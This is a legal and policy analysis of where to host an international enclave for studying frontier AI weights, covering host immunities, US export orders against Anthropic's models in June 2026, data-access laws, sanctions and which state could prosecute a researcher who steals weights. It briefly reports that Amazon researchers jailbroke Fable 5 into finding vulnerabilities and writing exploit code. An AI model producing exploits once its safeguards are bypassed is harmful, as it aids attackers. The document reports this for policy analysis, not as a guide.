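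The Gulf states have plenty of electricity and large data centres already, but the strikes of 2026 count against them. The United States would be the easiest host for American developers because their models would not have to leave the country. But Chinese researchers would need American visas, and a president could revoke the organisation's status under the 1945 Act if no treaty protected it.

The Netherlands has shown that it can protect an organisation from a capable intelligence service. It is also a member of NATO and the EU, which would reassure American developers more than Chinese scientists. Switzerland belongs to neither and already has a statute for new organisations. Singapore, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggested for their own consortium, has good relations with both the United States and China but has far less experience as a host.

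The Netherlands looks like the stronger choice for a group of American allies. If China were a full member, Switzerland and Singapore would probably be the only hosts both sides could accept, and the developer's home state might still refuse to send a current model there.

### Who controls what

The organisation's head would decide who enters, subject to the exceptions in the headquarters agreement. The loan contract should guarantee the developer's engineers escorted access for repairs.

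Access depends on more parties than at the other sites. The developer and its home state can still hold back new versions, perhaps even if the home state joins the organisation. The ITER Agreement, for example, does not require members to transfer technology contrary to their own export controls. The host can also give notice or invoke a security exception.

The other member states can also shut a country out. In December 2023, CERN's Council decided not to renew its cooperation agreement with Russia because of the invasion of Ukraine. The agreement expired on 30 November 2024, and several hundred scientists from Russian institutes lost their access. Russians who worked for institutes elsewhere could stay. Neither host could have made this decision alone, which is some comfort to a participating state. But a state that fell out with most of the others would still lose its place at an enclave,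 and its researchers might have to leave experiments unfinished.

The organisation's own security staff would watch the researchers, and its logs would be inviolable. CERN and ITER forbid their staff to take instructions from any government, but that rule is hard to enforce, particularly for employees on loan from a national ministry who expect to return to it. A participating state would be less exposed than at a host government's site, but some staff might still report to their own governments.

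Immunity does not help anyone verify the model. Specialists from several countries could examine the copy in the enclave, and their joint opinion would carry more weight than one government's. To compare that copy with the public model, they would still need access to the developer's servers. The founding treaty could oblige each member state to secure that access from its own companies, but this would work only if the developer's home state joined.

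An enclave would need a new rule for publishing its findings. CERN must publish, and ITER must do so after a reasonable period that allows for patents, but an enclave's council would have to be able to delay a dangerous result. If publication required a unanimous vote, any member could block the publication of a finding that embarrassed its own industry. It would be better to publish automatically after, say, ninety days unless a large majority voted for a longer delay, and to give every member's security agency the result immediately.

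Immunity raises a similar problem, which an enclave should handle as CERN does. At ITER, the members' council must agree unanimously before the organisation waives a staff member's immunity, so if a staff member stole something, their own government could block the waiver. CERN's Director-General can decide alone to waive an official's immunity, and must do so when the immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the laboratory.

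### Is the independence worth the trouble?

The case for this site is strongest when the participants distrust each other. No single government could enter at will, read the logs or classify the results, and researchers from rival states could work on the same terms. Other countries would also be more likely to believe their findings. A Chinese ministry has little reason to accept an American laboratory's assurance that an American model is safe, but it might accept a report that its own scientists had helped to write. ITER, whose members include China, Russia and the United States, suggests that rivals can share a facility for many years, although they share a jointly built machine there rather than a single company's most valuable secret.

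An international AI body could start work while its members negotiated the permanent terms, either under provisional arrangements or as a guest of an existing organisation. This partly answers critics who object that a treaty organisation would arrive too late to be useful. CERN's founders signed a preliminary agreement in February 1952, and the permanent organisation came into being in September 1954. ITER's treaty took eleven months from signature to entry into force, but the members began to apply it provisionally on the day they signed it, and the European Commission had given the organisation legal capacity and immunities in the EU a few days earlier. Reaching agreement is the slow part under any legal form, and ITER's members bargained for years before they signed.

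Developers are likely to worry more about security. A new organisation would have staff from many countries, no secrecy law of its own and no power to imprison anyone. A partial solution is to follow the host's security rules, as ITER does. It must comply with French law on protection against malicious acts, and French authorities check that it does. An enclave could similarly accept the host's standards for vetting, locks and guards, and let the host's security agency test them when no research was in progress. The tests would teach the agency a good deal about how to break in, so a developer would have to decide whether the host or outside thieves posed the greater risk. For an American company with a site in The Hague or Geneva, it is probably the thieves.

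## Export controls and other powers of the developer's home state

A headquarters agreement can keep the host state's police out of an enclave, but the developer's home government can act without entering it. It can order the company to withdraw the model, bar researchers by nationality or demand records the company keeps abroad, and it can punish the company at home for disobeying. In June 2026 the United States gave Anthropic an order of this kind, and within hours the company switched off two of its models worldwide.

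### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, saying it now needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that the company had about ninety minutes to comply.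 Because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it shut everyone out of both models but kept its older ones available.

Lutnick's stated reason was a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave no details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around the model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

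The two sides disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), recounts that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. More than eighty cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Anthropic's evidence is more specific than anything the government appears to have published, though Anthropic also had the most to gain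 from ending the ban early.

The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than a hundred American institutions. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models.

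In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for reimposing them and provides no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

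Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch". In *The Anthropic episode* (2026), Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues against reading the order as a deliberate move against Europe or other allies. An enclave would lose its model whatever the motive, but the motive affects how it could prevent a repeat. If fear of foreign spies drove the order, a well-guarded enclave might expect an exemption. If the administration was punishing Anthropic, with which it had been quarrelling since at least February, the enclave's security would make no difference. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities, which gives some support to the explanation that it was punishing Anthropic.

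### The legal basis for the order

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce regularly sends these letters to American chip companies about certain customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the authority as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented. Kessler told Congress that the letters do not require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

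The letter cites a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a rule in the Export Administration Regulations on items that might reach the military intelligence services of listed countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives questioned whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice steps that the Act requires. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

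Much of the legal argument is about whether letting someone chat with a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that it probably does not, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The government could answer that a rival can train its own model on many of the original's replies and so reproduce much of what the original can do. But the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

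These objections would give an enclave little protection. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export control, and Harvard Law Review also describes access to them as a probable "release" of technology, which is what triggers the rules. The law therefore most clearly covers the researchers with the deepest access.

A restricted interface might let researchers study a model without its weights being released to them. BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not a release because it reveals nothing. A researcher who submits code and gets back only a chart could argue on this basis that nobody has released the weights to her, but not if she could also open the files.

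The standing control list no longer has an entry specifically for weights. The Biden administration created one in January 2025, the Trump administration announced its repeal that May, and BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed it in November 2026. A developer could therefore probably send weights to Geneva without a licence one day and receive a letter forbidding it the next.

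### Export, re-export and deemed export

American export regulations generally continue to apply to a product of American origin wherever it goes, so moving a copy of an American model to Singapore does not exempt it.

An export ordinarily means sending something out of the country. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for export control also include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a deemed export. A re-export means sending an item from one foreign country to another, or releasing technology abroad to a citizen of a third country. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's user or use within the same foreign country. Lutnick's letter covered all of these.

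A deemed export is treated as going to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A researcher who was born in China and later became a French citizen counts as French. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign. Boston College's *Key Definitions* warns that a deemed export can happen in a demonstration, an oral briefing or a site visit. If a model is export-controlled, an engineer may need a licence to explain its unpublished design to a visiting foreign colleague over lunch.

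Export controls could also cover the researchers' own results. The regulations exempt fundamental research that scientists are free to publish. But an international enclave would need a council with the power to delay publication of dangerous findings, and it might lose the exemption as a result.

### International organisations and the licence exception

US export rules treat an international organisation as a foreign person, even if the United States is a member. The arms-export definition, *Foreign person* in the Code of Federal Regulations, expressly includes international organisations. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* aligned the civilian definition with it in 2016, and that definition also expressly includes them. A developer that handed controlled weights to an international body in New York would therefore be releasing them to a foreign person.

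The regulations are hard to apply to an organisation, because they treat a deemed export as going to the recipient's country of citizenship and an organisation has none. Licensing officials would probably look at the citizenship of the researchers instead, so a team from thirty countries would be as hard to license as the member whose country faces the strictest restrictions.

American companies can make some exports to international bodies without an individual licence for each shipment. BIS's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the text of section 740.11, covers international nuclear safeguards, chemical weapons inspections, the agencies of cooperating governments and the International Space Station. It is a useful model because it ties the permission to a public purpose.

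BIS added the Space Station to the list in 2010, citing a low risk of diversion and a high benefit (BIS 2010). An enclave could make a good case on benefit but would struggle on diversion, because a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place, which is impossible with a space station part. The exemption also covered only certain commodities, whereas an enclave would need one for technology and for the people who see it.

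A more promising design would exempt the use of weights inside a named building but still require a licence for any copy that leaves. The exemption of 26 June is a second model, since it covered whole organisations, including their foreign employees. Here too Lutnick kept some discretion, reserving the right to change the list of exempt entities "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

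Even a permanent exception could fail when it was needed. BIS can suspend licence exceptions without notice, and the letter of 12 June required an "individually-validated license", which suggests that a general exception would not have been enough. An exception for an enclave would have to state that it still applies after such a letter is issued.

### One researcher at three sites

Suppose a French citizen living in Paris wants to study the weights of an American model while an order like Lutnick's is in force.

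If the US government orders export controls on a model's weights and the enclave is in the developer's offices in California, giving a French researcher access to the weights is a deemed export to France. The developer must first obtain a licence, so her project stops the day the order is issued, even though the weights have not moved. The order may also shut out the foreign engineers who were going to supervise her. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights could exclude some of the people best able to fix the problem that worried the government.

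If an American developer sends model weights to an enclave in a British government laboratory, that is an export, and the licence can limit who uses them. Showing the weights to a French researcher there is then a re-export to France, even though she and the weights are both in Britain. American officials could not arrest the laboratory's director in England for ignoring the licence, but they could refuse Britain the next model or put the laboratory under trade restrictions like those that disrupted the Huawei centre in Banbury.

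If the enclave belongs to an international organisation in Geneva, the developer exports the weights to a foreign person, and the organisation re-exports them whenever it admits a researcher from another country. The organisation may have immunity in American courts, but the developer does not. Immunity could even make the export licence harder to get, because the organisation could turn away the officials the Commerce Department sometimes sends abroad to check that licensed items are where they should be. The organisation would probably have to promise to admit them, and members other than the United States might insist on sending observers.

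The hardest choice is who should hold the decryption keys for the model weights. If the developer kept them abroad to guard against a raid by the host state, its home state could order it to stop sending them. If the organisation held the keys, its work could continue despite such an order, but the host state might seize the keys and weights together. No arrangement removes both risks, so the parties have to decide whether they are more worried about the home state or the host state.

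In a November 2026 rule, BIS also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The rule weakens Singapore's case as a neutral host because an international organisation is not an American company, so an enclave there might need a licence for its chips, whether or not it needed one for the model.

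### Orders for data held abroad

Export controls restrict what foreigners may receive. Another law, the CLOUD Act of 2018, helps the American government obtain data that companies hold in other countries. It grew out of a case in which Microsoft refused to give American prosecutors emails it stored in Dublin, even though they had a warrant. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. Congress then required providers of communications, storage or computing services to produce customers' data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States.

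Under the Act, officials in a criminal case normally need a warrant from a judge to read the contents of files, and the provider can object that the order conflicts with foreign law. But the order goes to the company, so officials don't have to enter a foreign building or ask the host state. In June 2025 the legal director of Microsoft's French subsidiary told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French public data would never reach American authorities without French approval. He added that this had never happened.

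The American government would hardly need the Act to obtain the weights, because the developer keeps the originals in the United States. The Act poses more of a risk to the enclave's notes, test questions and unpublished findings. If the enclave rented storage in Switzerland from an American cloud provider, a court in Virginia could order the provider to produce them. If the developer kept the logs of the researchers' work, an ordinary subpoena might be enough, since American courts have long made companies produce documents from their foreign offices. If the organisation kept everything on its own machines, there would be no American company that a court could order to hand it over.

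Status under American law would help even an enclave on another continent. If the president had designated it under the 1945 Act, as Bush did for ITER, the organisation could ask an American court to cancel an order to its cloud provider, because the Act protects an organisation's property wherever it is and whoever holds it. Encryption would still be sensible, since that status can be revoked.

### Sanctions and the International Criminal Court

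The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for war crimes and similar offences. It has a headquarters agreement with the Netherlands, and its premises in The Hague are inviolable. On 6 February 2025, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, President Trump signed an executive order authorising sanctions on the court's officials. The first person sanctioned was its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The order made it illegal for Americans and American companies to provide him with goods or services.

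In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address, that he had moved to a Swiss provider, and that he had lost access to his British bank accounts. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection of the sanctioned official, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court itself. It did not explain publicly who had decided to disconnect him. In either account, an official of an international court lost his work email without anyone entering the premises. That October the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

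RUSI notes that Microsoft had promised European governments in April 2025 that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend services. The pledge is poorly suited to sanctions, which apply automatically to every American company that deals with the person named, so there may be no order addressed to Microsoft for it to challenge.

US sanctions on the director of an enclave could do similar damage. An American developer could not safely sign a loan contract with the director. American scientists could break the law by helping the director with a report, even in Geneva, because US sanctions bind American citizens abroad.

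Export rules can also apply to a country's citizens wherever they work. In October 2022, the United States restricted Americans' support for advanced chip production in China. ASML, a Dutch company that makes chip-making machines, responded by telling its American employees to stop serving customers there. An enclave that relied on American engineers could suddenly lose them, even if all its machines and code came from elsewhere.

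The United States never joined the ICC and has opposed it for years. An AI body that the United States had helped to found would be a less likely target, though that could change if the body published something a president disliked.

### What a home state would have to promise

Access would be dependable only if a treaty bound the home state as well as the host. The home state should grant the enclave a standing licence covering the organisation, its approved researchers of every nationality and replacement parts for its computers. It should also promise not to order the developer to withhold keys, repairs or engineers from a project already under way. It should send requests for the enclave's data to the organisation's head, never to the organisation's suppliers, and its sanctions should exempt the organisation's officials for their official work. American sanctions rules already contain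 exemptions for the official business of many international bodies, including Gavi, the vaccine alliance.

The home state will want an exception for emergencies, with some reason. If a model turned out to have a dangerous ability that its safeguards did not contain, few people would want it to stay open to visitors until a notice period ended. Anthropic itself said in June that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments if the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. A treaty could let the home state suspend access for, say, thirty days, require it to show its evidence to the organisation's head, and end the suspension unless an agreed panel of experts extended it.

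In the June letters, Lutnick reserved his discretion both when he loosened the controls and when he withdrew them. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out of the voluntary testing process in Executive Order 14409. An administration that values this freedom would probably respond to such limits by insisting on deciding for itself what counts as an emergency. The United States took a similar position in trade law in December 2022, when it rejected World Trade Organization panel rulings against its steel and aluminium tariffs on the grounds that its national security decisions were not open to review.

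American courts might not enforce the promise either. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a treaty duty to obey the International Court of Justice could not be enforced in American courts without legislation. Texas then executed a Mexican prisoner whose case the international court had ordered the United States to review. Congress can also override a treaty with a later statute. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions like Lutnick's from most of the usual judicial review. The promise would be much stronger if Congress wrote it into the Act itself.

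The same questions would arise with a Chinese developer. China's Export Control Law of 2020 also covers Chinese companies and citizens supplying controlled items to foreign organisations and individuals. If the enclave held models from both countries, each government would have a reason to keep its promise, because the other could retaliate by withdrawing its own models. But neither government would probably send its best model on those terms.

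The contract between the developer and the enclave can reduce the damage. Spencer Fane advises customers to require prompt notice of any government action against a model and a plan for replacing it. An enclave could ask for both, and could keep an older model ready, since the June order did not affect Anthropic's earlier models. Researchers would lose time, and perhaps the chance to study the most interesting behaviour, but they could keep testing their methods during the legal dispute.

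## Which state can prosecute a leak

Export controls can keep a researcher from accessing a model's weights, but they cannot recover a copy she has already taken. If she takes a copy out of the facility, the developer will want her arrested, and at least three governments might claim the right to try her.

Suppose a scientist from France (state R) works for an international body that studies a model in an enclave in state H. The model belongs to a developer from the United States (state D). The scientist copies the weights onto a hidden drive. State H is the United States if the enclave is on the developer's premises in California, Britain if it is in a government laboratory there, and Switzerland if it is in the body's own building in Geneva.

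### Three states with a claim

H has the simplest claim because she copied the weights on its territory. A crime usually falls under the law of the place where it happens, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2023). H's police are also closest to the witnesses and the machines.

R can claim jurisdiction because she is its citizen. France, for example, applies its criminal law to serious crimes that French citizens commit anywhere, and to lesser ones if the act is also a crime in the country where it took place. For the lesser crimes, a French prosecutor can act only after the victim complains or the other country officially reports the crime. A developer that hoped to hide the theft from its investors might not complain.

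D's company has suffered the loss, but D has the weakest claim to prosecute if the enclave is abroad. Congress can apply American criminal law to conduct in other countries, and sometimes has. Even then, the government may be reluctant to prosecute for practical, legal or diplomatic reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

More than one state could try the same person for the same theft. American courts, for instance, can try someone whom another country has already tried for the same act.

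### The American trade-secret crimes

Two sections of the US criminal code cover the theft of trade secrets, and both treat copying as theft even if the developer still has the original. For commercial theft, under section 1832, prosecutors must prove that the thief meant the secret to benefit someone other than its owner economically, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. For economic espionage, under section 1831, they must instead prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, a body it controls or its agent. The maximum sentence is 10 years for commercial theft and 15 for economic espionage.

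The right charge depends on what the researcher wanted. If she meant to sell the weights to a start-up, the charge would be commercial theft, but if she meant them for a state laboratory in Paris, it would be espionage. Someone who published the weights on principle would be harder to prosecute, because she would be seeking no profit and helping no particular government. Prosecutors could argue that everyone who downloads a free frontier model gains economically, but courts do not appear to have considered that argument.

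#### The case of Linwei Ding

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, shows how hard it can be to prove a link to a foreign government. Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The pages described the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains its large AI models. During that period he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own company. He had booked a one-way flight to Beijing when the FBI searched his home in January 2024.

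In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors had shown the jury presentations in which he told investors about China's national policy on AI. He had also applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's government, saying he planned to help China obtain internationally competitive computing power.

On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the theft counts. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's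 *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). In October, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that Ding was appealing against his conviction.

A researcher on loan from a French government institute would have a closer link to a foreign state than Ding had. But if police caught her at the gate with the drive, prosecutors would still have to prove whom it was for. Ding's sentence is also a warning to developers, who may be counting on the threat of ten years in prison to deter thieves. A judge might punish the theft of a frontier model more heavily than the theft of data-centre documents.

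### When the theft happens outside the United States

The Department of Justice's *1140. Extraterritoriality*, from an archived manual for prosecutors, explains when section 1837 applies the trade-secret crimes abroad. Either the offender must be an American citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or someone must have committed "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States.

An American victim is not enough to bring a theft abroad under either section. A French citizen who copies an American company's weights in Geneva and takes the train to Lyon has probably not broken either one. She probably has if she also uploaded the weights to a server in Virginia or wrote to a buyer in California. An American colleague who copied the weights in Geneva would be liable even without a link like these to the United States.

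American export law might cover the gap if the weights were under an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. Taking them from Geneva to France without a licence could then be a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years. But the government would have sent the order to the developer, and prosecutors would have to prove that the researcher broke the rules wilfully.

A developer that lends its model to a foreign enclave therefore has to rely mainly on the host's criminal law, and should read it before signing. English courts, for example, have not treated information as property that can be stolen since *Oxford v Moss*, a late-1970s case about a student who obtained an exam paper in advance. Prosecutors in England would need to charge another crime, such as fraud by abuse of position, computer misuse or the trade-secret offence in the *National Security Act 2023*, which requires a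 link to a foreign power.

Swiss law has different gaps. It punishes people who obtain computer data specially secured against them, but this may not apply to the researcher if her job gave her access to the weights. It also punishes passing business secrets to foreign recipients, but only if the secrets have a link to Switzerland. A prosecutor would have to argue that an American company's model acquired this link when the organisation in Geneva borrowed it. The simplest solution would be for the host to make it a crime, before the first model arrives, to take weights out of the enclave without permission.

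### Immunity for officials and visiting experts

The 1946 Convention on the UN's privileges and immunities distinguishes between officials, who work for the UN permanently, and experts who carry out missions for it. Section 18 gives officials immunity for their words and acts in an official capacity. Section 19 gives full diplomatic immunity to the Secretary-General and the most senior officials.

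Section 22 gives experts more protection from arrest and seizure than the rule for ordinary officials does. Experts have immunity for what they say and do in the course of their mission, and the authorities may not arrest or detain them or seize their personal baggage while it lasts, including travel time. If an enclave's treaty copied these terms, its visiting researchers would probably count as experts. The police could then arrest a permanent employee who stole the weights, because stealing them was no part of her job, but they could not arrest a visitor who did the same, or take the drive holding the weights from her suitcase, until the organisation waived her immunity. If the organisation ended her mission instead, she might still have protection on the journey home.

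Under sections 20 and 23, the Secretary-General has the right and the duty to waive immunity when he believes that the immunity would impede justice and that waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. An enclave's head with the same power would have to decide within hours. A public trial might expose weak security, and prosecutors would probably also ask for the organisation's logs, which need separate consent. It would be safer for the treaty to lift protection from arrest automatically whenever guards find model weights on someone leaving the building.

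The organisation itself can dismiss the researcher, which would end their access but would not get the drive back. In 1956 the UN's Secretary-General dismissed Viktor Petrov, a Soviet translator, for activities beyond his official capacity, according to the United States Mission to the United Nations' *Press Release No. 2447* (1956).

The parties might also disagree about whether an act was official. The International Court of Justice considered a similar question in its 1999 advisory opinion on a dispute between the UN and Malaysia. Several companies had sued a UN expert for defamation over a magazine interview, and the Secretary-General had found that the expert was speaking in the course of his mission. The court held that national judges must give such a finding the greatest weight and can set it aside only for the most compelling reasons. The head of an enclave could therefore do much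 to protect a researcher by declaring that she had copied the weights on official business.

### UN employees accused of spying

American courts have tested this kind of immunity in several espionage cases against Soviet citizens who worked for the UN in New York.

In March 1949, US authorities arrested Valentin Gubitchev, an engineer who helped plan the UN's headquarters, and Judith Coplon, a US government employee accused of passing him secret papers. In *United States v. Coplon* (1949), the federal district court in New York held that UN employees have immunity only for official acts and that "unlawful espionage is not a function" of a UN employee. Gubitchev then argued that he was a Soviet diplomat with a diplomatic passport and an American diplomatic visa. The same court rejected this argument in *United States v. Coplon* (1950), because the United States had never received him as a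 diplomat and he had never worked as one there. It also held that it had to accept the State Department's decision on who has diplomatic status.

Igor Melekh headed the Russian section of the UN's language services. In October 1960, a grand jury charged him with conspiring to obtain maps, photographs and other information about American military sites. In *United States v. Melekh* (1960), a judge in New York applied the same test and ordered him to go to Illinois for trial. His diplomatic rank at home did not matter because the test depended on his work for the UN. The judge added that the UN could not have given him immunity from American law, even if it had promised to, because it is not a sovereign state. Similarly, the head of an enclave could not validly promise a recruit more immunity than the host had agreed to.

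Valdik Enger and Rudolf Chernyayev tried to buy documents about anti-submarine warfare from an American naval officer who was working with the FBI. By then the United States had joined the 1946 Convention. In *United States v. Enger* (1978), a federal judge in New Jersey again held that espionage was not among the men's official functions. A third man in the operation, from the Soviet mission to the UN, had diplomatic immunity and went home. The judge also gave a practical reason for the narrow rule, which was that the United States does not approve each UN employee in advance, so if all of them had full immunity, a hostile government could send in spies whom no court could try. The host of an enclave would have the same worry about researchers chosen by an international body.

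The courts rejected immunity every time, yet diplomacy decided what happened to the men:

- Gubitchev received 15 years, which the judge suspended at the State Department's request on condition that he left the country. Time's *Trials Day of Judgment* says the department was thinking of Americans behind the Iron Curtain.
- Melekh never stood trial. In 1961 the Attorney General asked the court to drop the charges if he left, and the judge reluctantly agreed, as Time's *Espionage One That Got Away* recounts.
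- Enger and Chernyayev received 50-year sentences, according to JTA's *A Special Day of Joy*. In April 1979 President Carter commuted them in exchange for five Soviet prisoners, the White House (1979) announced.

Gennady Zakharov, another Soviet employee of the UN, pleaded no contest to spy charges in 1986. The judge gave him probation and 24 hours to leave the country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zakharov Free, Flies Home; Iceland Summit Talks Set*. That day the American and Soviet governments also resolved the case of an American journalist arrested in Moscow. A researcher whose government badly wanted her back might go home in a similar exchange, but a French scientist probably would not, because France is unlikely to arrest Americans to bargain with.

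These precedents are strong evidence that immunity would not protect a thief, but theft may be harder to distinguish from official work in an enclave. The courts easily separated the spying from the job because planning buildings and translating documents have nothing to do with military secrets. An enclave researcher handles weights every day, and copying them to another machine may be part of her work. She would find it difficult to explain a hidden drive, but might be able to explain a file moved to the wrong server. The enclave should have written rules on who may copy what, so that a court can tell where her official functions end.

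### If she is still in the host country

#### On the developer's premises in California

FBI agents with a warrant could enter the building, take the developer's logs and arrest her at the gate. The trade-secret sections would apply without section 1837 because the theft took place in the United States. She would have immunity for official acts only if the president had designated her organisation under the 1945 Act and the State Department had accepted her as a member of the organisation's staff. If a treaty gave her the stronger immunity that chemical weapons inspectors have, the agents would have to wait for a waiver.

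#### At a government laboratory in Britain

British police could enter with the laboratory's cooperation and arrest her, unless British law protected her as an expert. The United States could ask for her extradition, but it would first need an American criminal law that covered what she did in Britain. Even then, Britain might not want to send the evidence abroad, because anyone who read the secret laboratory's logs could learn how it guards its machines. Britain could instead try her itself and ask the judge to hear the most sensitive parts in private.

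#### On an international organisation's premises in Geneva

Swiss police would need the organisation's consent to enter the building. They could arrest a permanent employee outside it, but might need a waiver of immunity to arrest a visiting expert. The organisation could also collect the evidence itself and hand it over, if its staff knew how to preserve a disk so that a court would accept it.

American agents could do very little in Switzerland without Swiss permission. Swiss law makes it a crime to carry out official acts for a foreign state there without authorisation, so an FBI agent who questioned witnesses in a Geneva hotel could go to prison.

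### If she is already back in France

The United States, Britain and Switzerland would each have to ask for her extradition once she is in France. Extradition is the procedure by which one state hands a suspect to another for trial. It usually depends on a treaty, and the act normally has to be a crime in both countries. Many states also refuse to extradite their own citizens. France refuses to extradite its citizens to any of these three possible hosts, and Chinese law forbids extraditing Chinese citizens to any country.

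France surrenders its citizens to other EU countries under the European arrest warrant, though it can ask that they serve their sentences at home. The Netherlands would therefore have a much better chance of getting a French thief back than Switzerland would. This advantage would not apply to researchers from outside the EU.

A more serious-sounding charge can make extradition harder. Most extradition treaties exclude political offences, of which espionage is a traditional example. In 1998 Britain asked France to extradite David Shayler, a former British intelligence officer accused of disclosing official secrets. He was not a French citizen, but the Paris appeal court refused because it considered the offence political. Prosecutors who wanted the researcher back might do better to charge her with an ordinary computer crime.

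Hervé Falciani's case closely resembles the example. Falciani, a citizen of France and Italy, worked on computer systems at HSBC's private bank in Geneva. He copied the details of thousands of clients and left for France in 2008. When Switzerland asked for help, French police searched his home and seized his computer. French prosecutors then used the data to pursue French tax evaders. In 2015, a Swiss court sentenced him in his absence to five years in prison for industrial espionage, but acquitted him of obtaining data without authorisation. Spain twice refused to extradite him to Switzerland.

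If the researcher had taken a model's weights, the French authorities might be just as reluctant to give them up. They could return the drive and keep a copy. A treaty that provides for R to recover stolen weights should therefore specify who may open the drive and let the developer's representatives watch the police seal it.

France could try her itself. French law punishes the fraudulent extraction of data from a computer system with up to five years in prison. But the prosecutor would need logs and witnesses from the enclave, and a government that had received the weights might not want to help. States can agree in advance on which of them will prosecute, and this would at least prevent a dispute over that after the theft.

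She would also have to be careful where she travelled. In 2018 Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal aircraft engine technology from the American company GE Aviation. Belgium extradited him to the United States, where a judge sentenced him to 20 years. President Biden released him early in a prisoner exchange in November 2024.

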